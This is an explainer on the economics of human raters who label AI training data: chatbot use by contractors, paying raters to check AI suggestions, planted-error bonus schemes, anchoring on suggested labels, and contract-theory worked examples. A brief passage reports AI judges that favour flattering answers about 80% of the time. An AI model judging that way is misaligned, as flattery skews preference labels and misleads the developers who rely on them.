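21 workers, 5% of the total, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Removing them would have cut the overall rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A vendor might therefore do better to look for the few workers who often use AI than to inspect every label for signs of it.

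These were research participants, and rates among AI raters could be quite different. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, as much rating work is. But a rater with a steady job has more to lose if caught. Cox reported in September 2026 that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models for using AI to do it. The internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The dismissals show that some raters use AI, but not how common this is.

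If 1% of preference labels come from chatbots, the damage is probably negligible, but at 30% it would not be. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested AI judges that favoured flattery about 80% of the time. If 30% of raters passed on the choices of judges like these, flattering answers would win 59% of the labels instead of about half. That is more than the 55% in the earlier flattery example.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

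Developers often show raters an AI's suggested label and ask them to correct it. Major labelling platforms support this workflow, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) note in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The human raters who helped build *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, worked from a guideline that discussed the use of language models. When AI use is open like this, developers worry that raters will approve suggestions without checking them.

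Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that this worry grows as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A person who checks an AI that rarely fails spends nearly all their effort confirming correct answers, so the pay needed to keep them alert rises sharply. According to the business school's publication Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm may delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

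Yin, Su and Li give a version simple enough to work through. The AI's suggestion is wrong with probability p. A rater who makes effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, corrects a wrong suggestion with probability e and otherwise passes it on. The effort costs the rater e²/2, measured here in dollars, and the developer pays R for each correct answer. The rater's expected gain from a task is then

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

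At effort e, a little more effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and the rater's burden at the rate e, so the rater stops at e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the developer must pay R = 0.8/p.

| AI's error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay at effort 0.8 | Expected pay for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | $7.20 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | $79.20 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 | $799.20 |

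Checking always earns the rater an extra 64 cents and takes effort worth 32 cents. The rest of the pay is for answers that the AI got right by itself.

The rater's effort here depends on how often they believe the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the rater thinks it is wrong 2% of the time, a payment of $8 produces an effort of only 0.16. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misjudgements affect whether a better AI leads to better joint results.

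Yin, Su and Li proved that if a risk-neutral rater's pay is linear in the number of correct answers, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p as the error rate p falls. They also proved that pay must grow without bound under any rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more correct answers, though perhaps only as fast as log(1/p). Such rules include bonuses with a pass mark, random spot checks and, they argue, pay for agreeing with other raters. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the log(1/p) limit doubles, while linear pay has to rise tenfold.

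The proof of the general result requires one pay rule to produce the desired effort at every possible error rate. A developer that knows the error rate p can tailor the rule to it, which reduces pay more than the theorem suggests. With an error rate of 1%, it could pay $97.50 for a batch of 100 tasks only if all 100 answers are right. The rater again does best with an effort of 0.8 and wins the prize 82% of the time, so average pay is about 80 cents a task instead of $80. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the batch grows to 1,000 tasks, the average stays at 80 cents. If the batch size is fixed, however, pay per task still grows without limit as the error rate falls.

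Bohren and Kravitz used the same method when they paid workers only if ten duplicated images all matched. However, the developer needs trusted answers to all 100 tasks, and nearly all of them will only confirm that the AI was right. The developer could save money by checking one batch in a hundred, but the prize would then have to be about $9,750.

### Planting errors on purpose

Yin, Su and Li propose that the developer create the errors it wants raters to find. For a share ρ of tasks, chosen at random, it replaces the AI's suggestion with a wrong one, and it pays a bonus b for each of these planted errors that the rater corrects. The rater's expected gain from effort becomes ρbe − e²/2, so the rater chooses

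e = ρb

The AI's own error rate doesn't affect the rater's effort or expected bonus. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and correcting one pays $16, the rater's effort is 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8, or 64 cents a task, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or once in a million. Planting fewer errors costs no more in bonuses if the bonus for each correction, b, rises in proportion, although a rater who dislikes risk would dislike the rarer, larger payments.

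Developers can also use planted errors to see which raters are reading the AI's answers. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a rater does 1,000 tasks a week, 50 of them with planted errors. A rater with an effort of 0.8 will correct about 40 of the 50, and one who approves everything will correct none. On 50 ordinary test questions with the AI's usual suggestions attached, the same two raters would average 49.9 and 49.5 right answers, which is too close for a developer to tell them apart.

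Yin, Su and Li tested the scheme in combination with a method for choosing which items most need a human label. They used a survey taken after the 2020 American election, to estimate approval of the candidates' post-election messages, and a protein dataset. For an equally precise estimate, their method cost about 80% less than existing methods on the survey and about 70% less on the protein data.

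All the raters were simulated. A program generated the labels, and the raters put in exactly the effort that the formula predicts. The savings therefore show that the statistical design works if people behave as the model predicts. The method still did better than the others in a further simulation where raters put in only 25–75% of the predicted effort. Neither simulation shows whether a real person who knows about the bonus would check every suggestion, some, or none.

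Planted errors could help even without a bonus, by keeping raters alert. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked an AI's work less when the stakes seemed low, time was short or they felt confident in the AI. One recalled that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. A rater who encounters an error in one task out of twenty may stay more alert than one who encounters an error in one out of a thousand.

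### Whether raters can spot the planted errors

A rater's effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted error. If some planted errors are easy to recognise, so that the chance of one in an ordinary-looking task seems to be 4% instead of 5%, effort on those tasks falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If raters can recognise every planted error immediately, they will correct those and approve everything else.

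The safest source of wrong suggestions is the AI's own history. Yin, Su and Li propose reusing suggestions that the AI got wrong and a rater later corrected. These don't look artificial, but the supply is limited and includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. The answers that fooled Wen and colleagues' reviewers would not be included. A developer that relied on this supply would be paying raters to get better at finding the errors they already find.

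A developer can instead plant errors by altering correct suggestions, and can make as many as it wants. Yin, Su and Li think that planted errors need not closely match natural ones in tasks like proofreading, where most of the work is finding mistakes. That seems right as long as raters have to read in the same way to find both kinds. But if the planted errors are all changed figures, raters will learn to check figures and skim the argument.

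None of this works directly on a rater who secretly uses an outside chatbot, because the developer can't alter the chatbot's replies. But the developer can mix in tasks that popular chatbots get wrong, so that a rater who copies the chatbot fails tasks a careful person would pass. Yin, Su and Li offer this as a second-best option because it may distort the mix of tasks. The developer would have to keep replacing these tasks, since a new model may get last month's right, and they will get harder to find as chatbots improve.

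### Suggestions on matters of taste

Preference labels cause two further problems. The first is that a rater can collect every bonus by reversing every suggestion without reading, because there are only two answers, and if a wrong suggestion is B, the right answer must be A. In the example, this rater earns 80 cents a task for no effort, while a careful rater earns 64 cents. The model leaves this strategy out, because in it raters never overturn a correct suggestion. A developer could solve the problem by also including suggestions it knows to be right, and withholding the bonus from anyone who overturns more than a few of them.

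Planting wrong suggestions can't fix the second problem. This method works on the wool jumper pair because the bleach answer is plainly worse, but when a pair splits careful people 60 to 40, neither suggestion is wrong.

A suggestion seems to influence even attentive people in such cases. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw a language model's suggested labels, and they took the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. They were no faster than people who saw no suggestions and did not fail comprehension questions noticeably more often, so most of them were probably still reading. They also felt more confident in their answers.

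Suppose an AI suggests the brief answer in every pair, 60% of careful raters would choose it without the suggestion, and half of the raters accept whatever the AI suggests. The brief answer then gets 80% of the labels. The reward model's score gap between the brief and longer answers grows from 0.41 to 1.39, whereas it would have shrunk if those raters had clicked at random. Training therefore pushes towards brevity more than three times as hard as people's preferences justify.

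High agreement would make these labels look excellent too. Schroeder and colleagues found that language models scored significantly higher when the researchers graded them against labels made with AI suggestions. For matters of taste, a developer probably shouldn't show raters a suggestion. To measure the effect of suggestions, it can hide them from a random group of raters and compare the results.

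### When checking stops being worth its price

Planted errors hold down the cost of checking, but each check prevents fewer errors on average as the AI improves. With an effort of 0.8, a rater prevents 0.08 errors per task when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 0.0008 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The table shows how much harm an error would have to do for checking every task to be worth its cost, leaving out base pay and the cost of making the planted errors.

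| AI's error rate | Pay per correct answer | Bonus for planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $98 | $8 |
| 1% | about $10,000 | $80 |
| 0.1% | about $1 million | $800 |

The remedy is a large improvement, but the break-even harm still rises tenfold each time the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level. A developer could also pay for less effort. If an error costs $80 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the developer does best with an effort of 0.4, which costs 16 cents a task and prevents 32 cents' worth of harm.

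A single wrong training label usually does little harm. By the rule in the section on careless labels, labels with 1% random errors are worth 96% as much as perfect ones, and checking at an effort of 0.8 would raise that to about 99%. A developer shouldn't increase its spending on labels by more than about 3% for that gain. The case for checking depends on errors that all lean the same way, such as those caused by a taste for flattery.

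Checking an AI's answers costs much less when someone can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton passes on the advice that firms should prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all of its errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the tasks, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The developer can send raters only that tenth and pay $8 per correct answer, without planting any errors. This catches 80% of all the errors for 78 cents a task, averaged over all tasks, which is a hundredth of what the developer would pay if the errors could be anywhere.

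### Paying people to decide for themselves

Bastani and Cachon's argument and the planted-error scheme both depend on the assumption that money changes how much people rely on AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 180 people on Prolific, reported in *When Thinking Pays Off*. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or go to another screen to choose their own.

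Accepting an AI's answer can make sense even for a rater who would be more accurate alone. If a right answer pays 6p and working one out takes effort the rater values at 1p, a rater who would be right 90% of the time gains 4.4p on average by solving the image, but 4.5p by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time.

One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving images on which the AI was unsure.

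| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often. Their effect on accuracy is much less certain. With only 60 people in each group, the changes of about one percentage point could easily be chance, though Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant. The most promising result is for images on which people tend to beat the AI: accuracy was 57% with the targeted bonus and 50% without a bonus.

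The flat bonus also raised the rate at which people chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer, from 17% to 45%. Some of them must have reached the same answer honestly, since more people were solving images. But participants also wrote that they chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer to collect the money. A developer that paid raters for "independent" judgements could expect the same behaviour, and would find it harder to detect because the rater's chatbot would be in another window.

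A bonus for catching planted errors avoids this, since a rater can't earn it by repeating the AI. This experiment included no such bonus, so it supports the general idea that pay affects reliance but doesn't test Yin, Su and Li's remedy.

### When AI makes careless work cheaper

AI can raise the cost of motivating people even if its error rate never enters the contract. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a careful worker always succeeds, a careless one succeeds with probability q, and pay can't fall below zero. To make care worthwhile, the employer must pay at least

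(c_H − c_L)/(1 − q)

for a success, where c_H and c_L are the costs to the worker of high and low effort. This is the rule from the first worked example. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of effort cheaper, but low effort more so, because it helps most with producing something acceptable.

Suppose a careful report costs a rater $15 in effort, a minimal one costs $5, and minimal reports pass half the time. To make careful work worthwhile, the developer has to pay $10/0.5 = $20 for each report that passes. If a chatbot cuts the costs to $13 and $1, careful work becomes easier, but the difference in cost grows from $10 to $12, so the developer has to pay $24.

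The developer may stop asking for careful work. If a good report is worth $30 to the developer and the rater's best alternative is worth $3, the developer used to make $10 by paying $20 for a careful report. With the chatbot, it would make only $6 from careful work but $11 by paying a flat $4 for a minimal report that succeeds half the time. The rater's gain, after effort, falls from $5 to $3. The developer gains $1 and the rater loses $2, so together they are worse off. Fahn and colleagues show that both sides can lose because workers use chatbots whether or not the employer wants them to.

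Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can also raise workers' rents through a higher q, the chance that a project succeeds when the worker shirks. In the earlier example without the chatbot, increasing the pass rate of minimal reports from 50% to 75% would raise the pay needed for careful ones from $20 to $40.

These results depend on what the AI does for the rater. A tool that proposes a verdict mostly helps raters who want to skip the reading, but one that finds the source for each claim and shows them side by side could make checking much easier while saving careless raters very little effort. If such a tool cut the cost of the rater's effort to $8 for a careful report and $4 for a minimal one, the developer could get careful work for $11, just enough to cover the rater's effort and outside option.
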